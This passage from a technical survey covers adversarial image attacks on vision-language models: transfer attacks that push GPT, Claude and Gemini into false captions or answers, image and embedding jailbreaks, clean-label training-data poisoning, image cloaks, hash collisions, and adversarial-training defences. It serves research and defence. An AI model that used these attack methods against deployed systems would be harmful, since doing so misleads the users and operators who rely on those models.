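The improvement over AttackVLM is 0.06 on BLIP-2, the only one of the three with a Q-Former, and less than 0.02 on the other two. The paper calls these attacks black-box, but each open victim had the same vision encoder as its surrogate, so the attacks on those models had what this report calls encoder-only access.

The results on commercial models are better evidence of transfer. Cao and colleagues tried to make the victim model give a chosen false answer to one question about a picture while still answering an unrelated question correctly. This worked on 54% to 83% of pictures with the open models, but on only 24% with OpenAI's GPT and 15% with Google's Gemini. The best earlier method succeeded on 18% with GPT and 8% with Gemini. Each commercial test used 100 pictures, so the improvement on GPT is a difference of six pictures.

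The attack didn't disturb much else, since GPT still answered 87% of the unrelated questions correctly. A variant that held 29 of the 32 vectors near their original values raised that accuracy to 92% but lowered the attack's success rate to 22%.

### Many target images and more surrogates

*VCP-Attack* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, CVPR 2026) replaced the single target picture with 50 pictures of the target subject. The loss pulls the altered image's representation toward these and pushes it away from 50 pictures of the original subject. The attack ran on eight large encoders trained to match images with text, with ε = 16/255.

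Before comparing representations, the method projects them onto the ten directions in which they vary most, to keep what different encoders have in common. Across 1,000 reference images, the ten strongest patterns of variation overlapped between pairs of surrogates by 0.60 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ten weakest overlapped by 0.12, and random sets of ten by 0.01. An attack that matches every component of a surrogate's vector uses part of its perturbation budget on components that have little counterpart in another encoder.

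The attack succeeded 94.2% of the time on seven open models. It averaged 83.1% across GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, with 95.6% on GPT-4o alone. On the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, it averaged 75.3%, compared with 55.8% for M-Attack.

Several changes to the method each reduced the rate on the open models:

| Version | Average success, seven open models |
|---|---|
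| Complete method | 94.2% |
| 5 pictures of each subject instead of 50 | 89.4% |
| 4 surrogates instead of 8 | 87.6% |
| No pictures of the original subject | 86.2% |
| M-Attack, same images and judge | 71.9% |

Several components contribute to the 22-point lead over M-Attack. The choice of encoders may explain much of it, because all eight were large, while two of M-Attack's three were small versions of CLIP. Running M-Attack on the same eight encoders would show how much of the lead comes from that choice. The larger ensemble is slow, taking about three and a half minutes per image on an H100, a data-centre graphics card.

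### Where the perturbation fails to carry over

Zhang and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks on a surrogate often leave the victim's caption intact because different models rely on different parts of the picture. They ranked the patches by importance for several models and compared the top fifth from each. For CLIP ViT-L/14 and LLaVA, the overlap (shared patches divided by all patches in either set) averaged 0.112. Two random fifths would overlap by about 0.111, so CLIP's ranking was essentially useless for predicting LLaVA's. A map of the regions most relevant to a written description of the picture did better, with an overlap of 0.223.

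Their attack therefore concentrates the perturbation on those regions. GPT-4o generates a short caption, and the attack finds the patches that CLIP associates with each noun phrase. It then takes 100 PGD steps to push the vectors for those patches away from their original values. It also pushes the embedding of the whole image away from that of its caption. A fifth of the perturbation budget is spread evenly over all pixels, and the rest is distributed according to the map.

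The choice of surrogate mattered more than the refinement. With LLaVA as the victim, the attack succeeded on 55.4% of captions when the surrogate was CLIP ViT-L/14, 36.6% with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The 55.4% looks low, given that *VEAttack* made LLaVA's captions almost useless with half the perturbation budget. The surrogate and LLaVA's encoder may not have matched exactly, since LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14, whose weights differ from those of the 224-pixel version. OpenFlamingo, which Zhang and colleagues say also uses ViT-L/14, failed on 99.8% of captions.

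The attack needed an ensemble of surrogates to work well on commercial models. With a single surrogate, its success rate on GPT-4o and Gemini was only about 20%, even at 16/255. With three CLIP surrogates and random resizing, the rate was 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. An older attack with the same ensemble and resizing reached 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7%, respectively.

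The comparison with older attacks is not quite fair, though, because the stated budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture. If the relevant regions cover a quarter of the image evenly, each colour value there can change by up to 27 levels. When Zhang and colleagues spread the budget evenly, success on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 37.8% to 31.2%, compared with 31.4% for the best older attack. On LLaVA and InternVL3, the even version still led by three to four points. So most of the gain on these open models came from allowing larger changes in the relevant regions.

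### How much depends on the test of success

The headline rates on commercial models come from quite different tests:

| Attack | Surrogates | ε | Images | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3 | 16/255 | 100 | judge scores similarity to the target above 0.3 | over 90% (GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, o1) |
| Q-Former attack | Q-Former and its encoder | 8/255 | 100 | victim gives the chosen false answer | 24% (GPT), 15% (Gemini) |
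| VCP-Attack | 8 | 16/255 | 1,000 | judge finds the caption closer to the target than to the original | 83.1% (average of three) |
| Grounding-Driven Attack | 3 | 8/255 on average | 1,000 stated | judge says the caption does not fit the original | 67–82% |

(Nearly every rate that Zhang and colleagues give for the open models is a multiple of 0.2%, as it would be with 500 images instead of 1,000.)

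M-Attack and VCP-Attack allow perturbations of up to 16/255, which is large by the standards of white-box work. *VEAttack* and *PA-Attack* ruined captions at 2/255. A test at 16/255 still measures transfer, but it provides little evidence about attacks that nobody would notice.

Language models do most of the judging. M-Attack's judge gives a similarity score, and a success cutoff of 0.3 is generous. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* tested M-Attack on six commercial models with stricter cutoffs. M-Attack succeeded 2% to 22% of the time at 0.8 and 0.2% to 6% at 0.9, while the paper's own attack succeeded 18% to 54% of the time at 0.8. The models and images differ from those in the original test, so the cutoff is not the only change. But M-Attack's average scores of 0.26 to 0.54 also suggest that many replies contain something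 of the target without describing it well.

Li and colleagues also counted how many of the target's keywords appear in the reply, using increasingly strict tiers. Under a loose tier, an attack can get credit for a coincidental match. For example, if the target shows a man on a horse and the original shows a man at a desk, an accurate description of the original already contains "man".

The judge for VCP-Attack reads the victim's caption and must choose whether it is closer to the description of the original image or of the target. The researchers run the judge twice, reversing the order of the descriptions, and count a success only if it chooses the target both times. This controls for any preference for the first option, but the judge cannot answer "neither". If the target is a zebra and the attack makes the victim describe a cockatoo as "a black-and-white striped pattern", the attack will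 probably count as a success.

The judge's task is simpler for untargeted attacks, and Zhang and colleagues tested how consistently different models perform it. On 100 examples, four judges from OpenAI and Google agreed with one another about 90% of the time on average, and all four gave the same verdict on 82. The researchers acknowledge that this measures agreement between models, not accuracy. Even with this level of agreement, any one rate could be off by several percentage points.

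A more serious problem is that the success rates in their tests on questions and labels don't match their definition of success. They count an attack as successful when it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, which would make the rate for unaltered images zero. The table gives unaltered images rates of up to 90%, so the figures must be plain error rates. LLaVA's error rate on questions about text in images is 64.2% under attack, only 13 points above its 51.2% with no attack. GPT-4o's rise from 2.2% to 32.0% on image labels is much stronger evidence.

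The results on questions about text also show why a noise control matters. Qwen2.5-VL answered 19.4% of these questions wrongly on unaltered images and between 52.8% and 58.4% under each of eight attacks. On image labels, results for the same eight attacks ranged from 23.4% to 51.0%. Such similar results on text from attacks of different strength suggest a common cause. One possible cause is that the researchers shrank the pictures before attacking them, which would make small print unreadable whatever the perturbation. Testing the model on the same pictures with random noise, or merely resized, would show whether this is the cause. Bhosikar and colleagues ran that kind of control on LeWorldModel and found that noise did no harm.

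A demonstration on chest X-rays also omits the model's error rate before the attack. GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 of 100 attacked X-rays, drawn evenly from four categories, and Zhang and colleagues describe this as an alarming risk to patients. Random guessing among the four categories would be wrong 75% of the time.

GPT-5.4 is the newest GPT model in any of these results, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released newer models that these tests do not cover. VCP-Attack's success rate was about eight points lower on its newer set of commercial models than on its older set, so the older rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for newer models.

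### Attacks on internal vectors, and image jailbreaks

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report results in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that seem to contradict this. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, but attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the models' representations are geometrically aligned.

Their argument starts with a network that computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of the input and $w$ is a list of weights. A second network computes exactly the same function but stores its representation in rotated coordinates. Any change to the input affects both equally. A change $\delta$ added directly to the representation has the effect $w\cdot\delta$ in the first network and $w\cdot(Q\delta)$ in the second, where $Q$ is the rotation. If $Q$ is random and the representation has $H$ numbers, the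 attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and the typical effect is smaller by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For $H$ = 4,096 this is about 1.2%. (The paper says that the harm falls exponentially with $H$. Its formula gives this slower decline for the average, and only the chance of a strong effect falls exponentially.)

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations of the pixels transferred to other classifiers, while perturbations of a hidden layer did so only occasionally, and only at the first layer. The researchers also optimised 80 embeddings at the start of a language model's prompt to get harmful replies. These embeddings almost never worked on an independently developed model, but they did work between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. The internal vectors of those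 versions had cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models.

A PGD attack on a surrogate encoder is an input attack by this definition. It uses the surrogate's representation to choose the perturbation, but what it sends to the victim is an image, and the victim computes its own representation from that. Rotated coordinates do no harm here. If the victim's encoder is $V(x)=QE(x)$ for a rotation $Q$, then

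$$\|V(x+\delta)-V(x')\|_2=\|E(x+\delta)-E(x')\|_2,$$

so an attack that leaves 12% of the distance on the surrogate leaves 12% on the victim too. Transfer requires the two encoders to treat the same images as similar, and they can do that in entirely different coordinates.

Two earlier groups made image jailbreaks, pictures that get a vision-language model to comply with harmful requests, and found that these did not transfer to other models, even when one group optimised them on eight models at once. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the way an image reaches the language model. It arrives through an adapter that every developer trains separately, so it is effectively a perturbation of the model's internal state. In their tests, text jailbreaks made on two vision-language models did transfer to others, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the model attacked. Perturbations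 placed after the adapter and optimised on the language model alone also transferred.

This is too broad as a statement about all image attacks, because M-Attack and its successors do change how commercial models describe images. M-Attack changes what a picture appears to show, which every vision-language model has learned to extract, whatever its adapter does. A jailbreak image has to produce vectors that make one particular language model behave in a particular way, and nothing in a second model's training would make it react to those vectors in the same way. The images that Bailey and colleagues optimised for a fixed sentence are similar, and they failed on a third model even after being trained on two.

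This explanation fits the results but is still partly conjecture. The experiments also differ in their victim models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues tested only models that attach a separate encoder through an adapter, while the design of the commercial models is not public. A direct test would run both kinds of attack with the same surrogates, victim models and ε.

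## Image cloaks, poisoned training data and hash collisions

An altered picture can also affect a model that trains on it months later. Several research groups have released free programs that alter pictures for this purpose, mostly to protect people who post photographs or artwork online. Technically, the attacker is then the picture's owner, who alters it before publishing, and the opponent is whoever copies it from the web.

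### Poisoned training images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier to mislabel one particular test picture that they could not alter. Suppose the test picture $t$ shows an aeroplane. The attacker takes a picture $b$ of a frog and changes it slightly until its representation is close to that of the aeroplane. Anyone who checks the training data still sees a frog and labels it "frog", so the attacker needs no control over the labels. The target representation is the vector $E(t)$ in the layer just before the class scores, and a penalty limits the size of the change:

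$$\min_x\ \|E(x)-E(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2 .$$

Each round takes a gradient step on the first term and then moves the image part of the way back toward $b$. A second version clips every colour value to within 2 brightness levels of $b$ after each step, and this projection makes it a PGD attack. Both versions succeeded every time in the main test.

That test copied a common way of building classifiers: keeping a public encoder unchanged and training only the last layer. Shafahi and colleagues used Inception v3 as the encoder, with 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish, and added a single poisoned photograph. They did this 1,099 times, each time with a different test picture as the target. The classifier mislabelled the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Its accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

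To see why training on the poison moves the decision boundary, write the last layer's score as $w\cdot E(x)$, with positive scores for "frog" and negative ones for "aeroplane". The poison $p$ starts with a negative score, because its representation looks like an aeroplane's, but its label is "frog". Training corrects this by adding a multiple $c$ of $E(p)$ to the weights. The score of the test picture then rises by

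$$c\,E(p)\cdot E(t)\approx c\,\|E(t)\|_2^2 ,$$

about as much as the poison's own score. Other aeroplanes in the training set have labels that pull the boundary back if it moves past them. The test picture is not in the training set, so nothing pulls it back.

A small example shows how poisoning can change the test picture's label without changing those of typical pictures. Let $w=(1,0)$, and let typical frogs and aeroplanes have the representations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The test picture is an unusual aeroplane at (−1, 2), with a score of −1. If the poison has the same representation as the test picture and training adds a quarter of it to the weights, they become (0.75, 0.5). The typical frog now scores 0.75 and the typical aeroplane −0.75, so both keep their labels, but the test picture scores 0.25 and is classified as a frog. The boundary has turned by about 34 degrees. In the real experiments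 it turned by 23 degrees on average.

Shafahi and colleagues note that a perfect success rate is not typical. Their last layer had 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 training images to fit, so training could always produce weights that gave the poison its label. With far more images than weights, training might leave the poison misclassified.

Poisoning was much harder when they retrained the whole network, a small CIFAR-10 classifier. The early layers learned to distinguish the poison from the test picture, so the poison's representation moved back among those of the frog images and the decision boundary hardly turned. To prevent this, they blended the test picture into each base image at 30% opacity and used 50 poisons made from different bases. This worked about 60% of the time when the test picture showed a bird and the base images showed dogs. The perturbation is no longer small,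 since blending can change a colour value by up to 76 levels.

The attack also depends on knowing the encoder. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collisions as reliable when the attacker has the model's weights. For unknown encoders, it uses an ensemble of surrogate encoders and scales the feature distances so that none dominates.

### Fawkes

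*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to whole identities. A Fawkes user alters, or "cloaks", every photograph of themselves before posting it. The program moves each photograph's representation toward that of a photograph of someone else, chosen from a public collection because that person's average representation is far from the user's. A company that trains a face-recognition model on the cloaked photographs gets a model that links the user's name with the wrong region of the representation space. When the model is later given an unaltered picture of the user, the picture's representation is closer to another person's region, so the model returns that person's name. The person whose photographs served as the target need not be among those the model is trained to recognize.

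A penalty limits the change. It is zero while DSSIM, a measure of how much two images differ in visual structure, stays below 0.007, and it grows with any excess. The search uses 1,000 steps of Adam.

When the user and the company used the same encoder, no unaltered photograph of the user was identified correctly. Protection was above 99% when the model covered more than six people but only 68% when it covered two, because with so few labels the user's own could still be the nearest. Cloaks made on one encoder worked less well on another until Shan and colleagues trained the user's encoder adversarially, which raised protection to at least 95% for every combination of encoders.

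For a test on deployed services, they used 82 photographs of one of the paper's co-authors. They uploaded 50 as training data and tried to identify the other 32. The table gives the share of those 32 that the service failed to recognise.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Cloak from the adversarially trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
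| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These results come from one face, and the services had only cloaked photographs to learn from. In laboratory tests, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's training photographs were uncloaked. To deal with such leaks, Shan and colleagues suggest a second online account with pictures of a different person, altered so that their representations match those of the user's real face. This is close to the method of *Poison Frogs*, and it kept protection above 87% when fewer than 31% of the photographs were uncloaked.

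### Why a published cloak is at a disadvantage

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that these tests did not account for changes over time. The user has to choose a perturbation before publishing a picture and cannot change it once someone has copied the picture, but the company chooses its encoder afterward and can replace it every year. A cloak therefore fails if any encoder later applied to the picture resists it. Better cloaks do not solve this, because they protect only new photographs. Faces change slowly, so the company can ignore the new photographs and recognise the user from the old ones.

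They tested this with two versions of Fawkes and with LowKey, a similar tool. They chose 20 people from a collection of 530 celebrities and altered each person's training photographs using the tools' strongest settings. With an encoder that the original Fawkes had targeted, the error rate was 55–77% for protected people and 8% for unprotected ones. They then examined two ways to get around the protection.

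The first approach needs only the public tool. A company can run Fawkes on photographs it already has, then train its encoder on the altered and unaltered versions, both labelled with the correct names. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the perturbations don't change as the new encoder trains. After this training, protected people were no harder to recognise than anyone else. A separate detector trained on similar pairs found altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall.

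An even simpler way to defeat cloaks is to wait for a newer encoder. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, had little effect on encoders other than the one it targeted. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, raised the error rate to 100% on its new target and worked on several older encoders, but failed on MagFace and on a version of CLIP retrained on faces. LowKey worked on MagFace but not on the retrained CLIP. When half of a user's photographs had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the version 1.0 cloak, the error rate on version 1.0's target was only 6%.

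MagFace (March 2021) and CLIP (January 2021) both came out before version 1.0 of Fawkes, although Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe them as later developments that overtook the cloaks. For that version, the result shows poor transfer to encoders that already existed. Their argument that newer models resist older perturbations is better supported by the results for the original Fawkes and by a separate test with ImageNet classifiers, in which PGD images made on an ensemble of models from 2015 had almost no effect on much later ones.

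The experiments also made the company's task easier by using clean, aligned photographs and protecting one person at a time. But they favored the protected person in another way, because every training photograph of that person was cloaked, which few people could achieve in practice. A single uncloaked picture could greatly reduce the protection. Shan and colleagues had conceded in the original paper that Fawkes was not future-proof and called it a first step.

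### PhotoGuard and image editing

PhotoGuard, introduced in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023), is meant to stop people from editing someone else's photograph with an image generator. It attacks Stable Diffusion, which can edit a photograph's encoded representation according to a written instruction before decoding it. The attack involves no training, so it is an ordinary attack on an encoder, carried out by the picture's owner.

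The attack uses PGD to push the image's representation toward that of a plain grey image, taking 200 steps of 2/255 within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. (The published pseudocode subtracts the accumulated perturbation from the already altered image at every step, which would soon exceed the budget if taken literally.) If the attack works, the generator receives something close to a grey rectangle and has little of the original to edit. It still follows the instruction, though. When the prompt was to put two men at a wedding, it produced two men in wedding suits, but the picture looked wrong. A second attack therefore targets the generator's final output. Computing gradients through the complete generator took too much memory, so Salman and colleagues used only a few of its steps.

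The PhotoGuard researchers made 60 edits and compared each with the edit of the unprotected photograph, using several measures of image similarity. On SSIM, where identical pictures score 1, the average was 0.58 with the encoder attack, 0.50 with the attack on the output, and 0.75 with random noise of the same size. These scores show that protection changes the edit, but the new edit may be just as convincing, and the researchers ran no user study to check. The comparison also favours PhotoGuard because the researchers chose a random seed (the starting point of the generator's noise) that gave a realistic edit of each unprotected photograph, then reused it on the protected copy. A forger could try many seeds on the protected copy too.

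Salman and colleagues warned that cropping, rotating or filtering a picture might remove the protection. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reports that merely saving a protected picture at a JPEG quality between 95% and 85% weakened the encoder attack enough to allow stable edits, and that stronger compression did so more reliably.

To deal with future encoders, they also proposed that the companies that develop image generators supply the protection and train each new model to react to the old perturbations. This would remove the disadvantage of moving first, but only for generators whose developers took part. Today the most capable editors are commercial services whose encoders the public cannot download. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested earlier protections, including perturbations designed to transfer, on such services and found them ineffective.

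### Glaze and the imitation of style

A forger with about twenty pictures by one artist can fine-tune an image generator (train it a little further) to produce new pictures in that artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), from the same group as Fawkes, tried to prevent this in *Glaze* and found that Fawkes did not work here. A face encoder keeps mainly the features that identify a person, but an image generator's encoder also keeps objects, positions and colours, so a general push on the representation wastes most of the perturbation on features unrelated to style.

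Glaze uses a generator to repaint the artwork in a different style, such as Van Gogh's, while leaving its subject and layout much the same. The repainted copy's representation is the target. Because the two pictures differ mainly in style, so do their representations, and the perturbation mainly changes how the encoder represents style. As in Fawkes, the perturbation is penalized only above a limit, here an LPIPS distance of 0.05. The search takes 500 steps of Adam.

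The main evidence is a survey of 1,156 artists, some of whom also took a longer survey. In each comparison, they saw four of an artist's real works beside four imitations and judged how well the protection had worked. The table shows the share who called it successful or very successful. The imitations were made with Stable Diffusion, except in the last row.

| Situation | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
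| No cloak | 4–5% |
| All works cloaked | 93–94% |
| Artist and forger use different encoders | over 90% |
| Only a quarter of the works cloaked | 87% |
| Forger adds noise or JPEG compression | over 87% |
| Forger also tries to repair the resulting pictures | over 85% |
| Commercial imitation service, all works cloaked | over 92% |

About 92% of the artists said they would post pictures with a cloak of this strength, and nearly a third would accept one four times as strong, which is plainly visible. Several said they would rather lose some image quality than lose their style to imitators.

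The ratings mix two kinds of success, because participants also counted protection as successful when the imitation was just a bad picture. A generator trained on noisy images produces noisy pictures, so a clumsy attempt to remove the cloak can raise the cloak's success rating. The figures for noise and compression therefore depend on how well the forger restores the image quality.

Shan and colleagues had applied denoising and upscaling tools to the finished imitations. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) improved on this by cleaning the artworks before training on them. They added random noise, then ran an upscaler, a program that enlarges pictures and fills in detail. Because the upscaler was trained on noisy images, it removed the noise and much of the cloak with it. They also found that Glaze protected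 less well than claimed when they only switched to a different standard fine-tuning script, without trying to defeat the cloak.

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, a similar tool called Mist, and Anti-DreamBooth, which targets a later part of the generator. They used 18 protected works by each of ten artists, five of them contemporary. Paid online workers saw an imitation made from cleaned works beside one made from unprotected works, and chose the better picture or, in a separate study, the one closer to the artist's style. If cleaning removed the protection entirely, the choices would split evenly. The researchers conclude that a forger can easily bypass all three tools, and that the resulting imitations can be indistinguishable in quality from imitations of unprotected art.

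The two user studies can both be right, because the artists judged Glaze against weaker forgery methods than the lay people did. Hönig and colleagues would have preferred to recruit artists, who may notice faults that online workers miss, but most of the artists they approached were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argue that lay opinion still matters because most potential customers are lay people.

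They told the developers before publication, and the developers released Glaze 2.1 to resist the specific attacks. *GLEAN* (2024) then trained a network to remove its perturbations and reported promising results. Having to publish first is somewhat less of a disadvantage for artists than for people cloaking photos of their faces, since an artist's style can change. More than 81% of the artists in the Glaze survey said theirs had, and half of those worried less about imitations of their old work.

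### Detecting and removing the perturbation

The developers of Glaze also released Nightshade, which alters pictures so that their representations do not match their captions. A generator trained on these pictures learns false associations. *Nightshade* (2023) presents this as a deterrent to companies that ignore requests not to use a picture. A company that tried to filter out the altered pictures would have to process millions or billions of images, and even a perfect filter would give artists what they want by excluding their pictures from training.

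That argument assumes that a company which detects the perturbation cannot remove it. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a system that detects and removes it. They trained an autoencoder on publicly available protected images to discard what a picture shows and output only the perturbation. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the system then computes the output's entropy, a measure of how much information it contains. It treats the picture as protected if the entropy exceeds a threshold, then subtracts the output from the picture. Subtraction works because a given tool's perturbations have a regular structure that a network can learn from examples.

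According to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, the system detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection effectively. It also reconstructs Glaze's perturbations. As with Fawkes, attackers can use the public tool to make the examples they need to defeat it. Keeping the tool private would exclude most artists, and making its perturbations less regular would help only pictures published later. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) notes the same disadvantage for protected images in general.

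### Hash collisions

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that should stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Apple developed one called NeuralHash and in 2021 planned to use it to find known images of child sexual abuse among users' photographs. A neural network encodes the picture as a vector, and the system reduces this to 96 bits. Each bit records only on which side of a fixed plane the vector lies:

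$$h_k(x)=\mathrm{sign}\big(a_k\cdot E(x)\big).$$

To give a picture the same hash as another picture $x'$, the attacker must match all 96 signs, but the two vectors can still be some distance apart. The target is therefore a region of the representation space rather than a single point.

People had extracted the network's weights from Apple's software and published them, so attackers could compute gradients. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek and colleagues (2021) forced a collision for about 90% of the images they tried. They report the average size of the changes instead of a fixed ε, and some changes were much more visible than others, as one would expect when an attack penalises large changes instead of projecting them back within a fixed limit. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, often hardly noticeable but sometimes conspicuous. They warn that such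 collisions could be used to attack the service provider or persecute political opponents, since an innocent picture would match an entry in the database.

Unlike with cloaks, the company moves first by committing to a hash function, and the attacker can test each picture against it before sending it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that attacks on a finished model favour the attacker, who can adapt to it. Apple could replace the network, which would probably spoil collisions made for the old one, but it would also have to recompute every hash in the database, and anyone who extracted the new weights could make new collisions.

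NeuralHash can fail even without a gradient-based attack. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) describes pairs of unaltered public pictures that share a hash by chance. Rotating, flipping or cropping a picture can also change its hash and so avoid a match. Giving a picture a chosen hash without access to the weights is harder, and in 2022 researchers did not yet understand NeuralHash well enough to design strong attacks of that kind.

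## Tests of defences

Developers can defend an encoder by retraining it, processing each image before encoding it, proving a limit on how far the representation can move, or rejecting images that look attacked. Retraining has been tested the most. Proofs give firmer assurance, but so far only for perturbations much smaller than those in most attacks.

### Retraining the encoder

Adversarial training uses PGD to find damaging perturbations, then changes the model's weights to reduce the damage. Methods for CLIP differ mainly in how they measure that damage.

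TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues proposed in 2022, measures it with text. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class, and picking the closest. Let $c_k(x)$ be the cosine similarity between picture $x$ and the caption for class $k$, and let $y$ be the correct class. TeCoA adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{c_y(x+\delta)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{c_k(x+\delta)/\tau}},$$

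where τ is a constant from CLIP's original training. The captions name the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), the text is there because ordinary adversarial training breaks the match between pictures and captions, and CLIP needs that match to recognise new classes.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two problems with this loss. It protects only the comparison with those 1,000 captions, so training can distort the vectors of other subjects. It also ignores the length of the vector, although a vision-language model may depend on it. Their own method, FARE, uses no text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $E_0$, and trains the new encoder $E$ to reduce

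$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|E(x+\delta)-E_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The maximisation is an untargeted attack on the representation, which FARE approximates with 10 steps of PGD. A small loss also keeps the vectors of unaltered pictures close to their old values, so a developer can put the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest of the model. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a picture's cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most $2\|E(x)-E_0(x)\|_2/\|E_0(x)\|_2$. If a vector of length 10 moves by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1.

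The same idea protects against targeted attacks. If every permitted image had a vector within η of $E_0(x)$, no attack could get closer than $D-\eta$ to a target at distance $D$ from $E_0(x)$. But FARE does not guarantee any particular η, because it trains only against the perturbations that PGD finds on the training images.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE and TeCoA encoders on ImageNet and tested them on 13 other image collections. Undefended CLIP averaged 73.1% on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack at 2/255. After training at 4/255, FARE scored 61.1% on unaltered pictures and 32.4% under attack at 4/255, compared with 54.2% and 31.9% for TeCoA. The half-point lead under attack comes from one collection of tissue images with only two labels, on which even undefended CLIP scored 52%. Without that collection, the two methods tie at 31%. FARE has a clearer advantage on unaltered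 pictures, but its losses relative to the original CLIP were uneven. On satellite photographs, it scored 18.3%, compared with 62.6% for the original CLIP.

### Newer training methods

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compared TeCoA and FARE with later methods, including its own, TRAG. The table gives average accuracy over 16 image collections, including ImageNet. The attack on each encoder used the same ε as its training.

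| Method | Small CLIP, 2/255: clean | Attacked | Small CLIP, 4/255: clean | Attacked | Large CLIP, 2/255: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 49.2% | 26.3% | 37.5% | 14.0% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.3% | 47.7% | 17.9% | 69.1% | 45.0% |
| TGA-ZSR (2024) | 52.6% | 29.3% | 43.9% | 18.7% | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| QT-AFT (2025) | 56.1% | 29.9% | 48.0% | 18.7% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
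| AGFT (2026) | 56.4% | 33.6% | 49.0% | 21.4% | 67.4% | 46.8% |
| TRAG (2026) | 59.6% | 35.1% | 54.6% | 22.2% | 70.8% | 49.5% |

Before any retraining, the small CLIP scored 65.6% on unaltered pictures and 0.35% under attack at ε = 2/255. The best method therefore lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by six points at this ε, and an attacker can still reduce the remaining accuracy by about 40%. Using a larger encoder raised accuracy under attack far more than switching from one recent method to another.

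TRAG's lead depends partly on which collections were chosen. On the small CLIP at 2/255, more than a third of its margin over the best rival, on both measures, comes from ImageNet, whose labels TRAG used in training. Cui and colleagues ran each of their two Auto-PGD attacks for 20 steps, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues used 100, so all the figures for performance under attack may be somewhat too high.

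Test conditions can change results by more than the gains that papers report. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which introduced TGA-ZSR, reports a 23.84% gain in attacked accuracy over FARE. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, the two methods tie on the small CLIP at 2/255, and FARE is a point ahead at 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), which introduced QT-AFT, reports that the original TGA-ZSR experiments trained on 100,000 64-by-64-pixel images and that the same settings work less well on ImageNet. It adds that TeCoA's developers used only two PGD steps in training, and that TeCoA improved when Schlarmann and colleagues used ten and changed some other settings.

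TRAG adds a weighted version of FARE's distance to the TeCoA loss. If $r$ is the difference between the new encoder's vector for the attacked picture and the original encoder's vector for the clean one, both scaled to length 1, the added term is

$$r^{\top}M_x\,r .$$

TRAG computes $M_x$ from how CLIP's text encoder responds to small changes in the embeddings of class names, giving the most weight to the names that best fit the picture. It penalises movement more in directions where that response is large, on the assumption that small changes in wording reveal which directions carry meaning. If $M_x$ were the identity matrix, the penalty would be the ordinary squared distance, which treats every direction alike.

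Cui and colleagues' measurements suggest that the distance a representation moves is a poor guide to the harm done. They compared each retrained encoder's vectors for attacked pictures with the original CLIP's vectors for the clean ones:

| Method | Squared distance from the original vector | Correct predictions kept under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | 0.194 | 39.7% |
| TRAG | 0.271 | 46.3% |
| AGFT | 0.613 | 45.0% |

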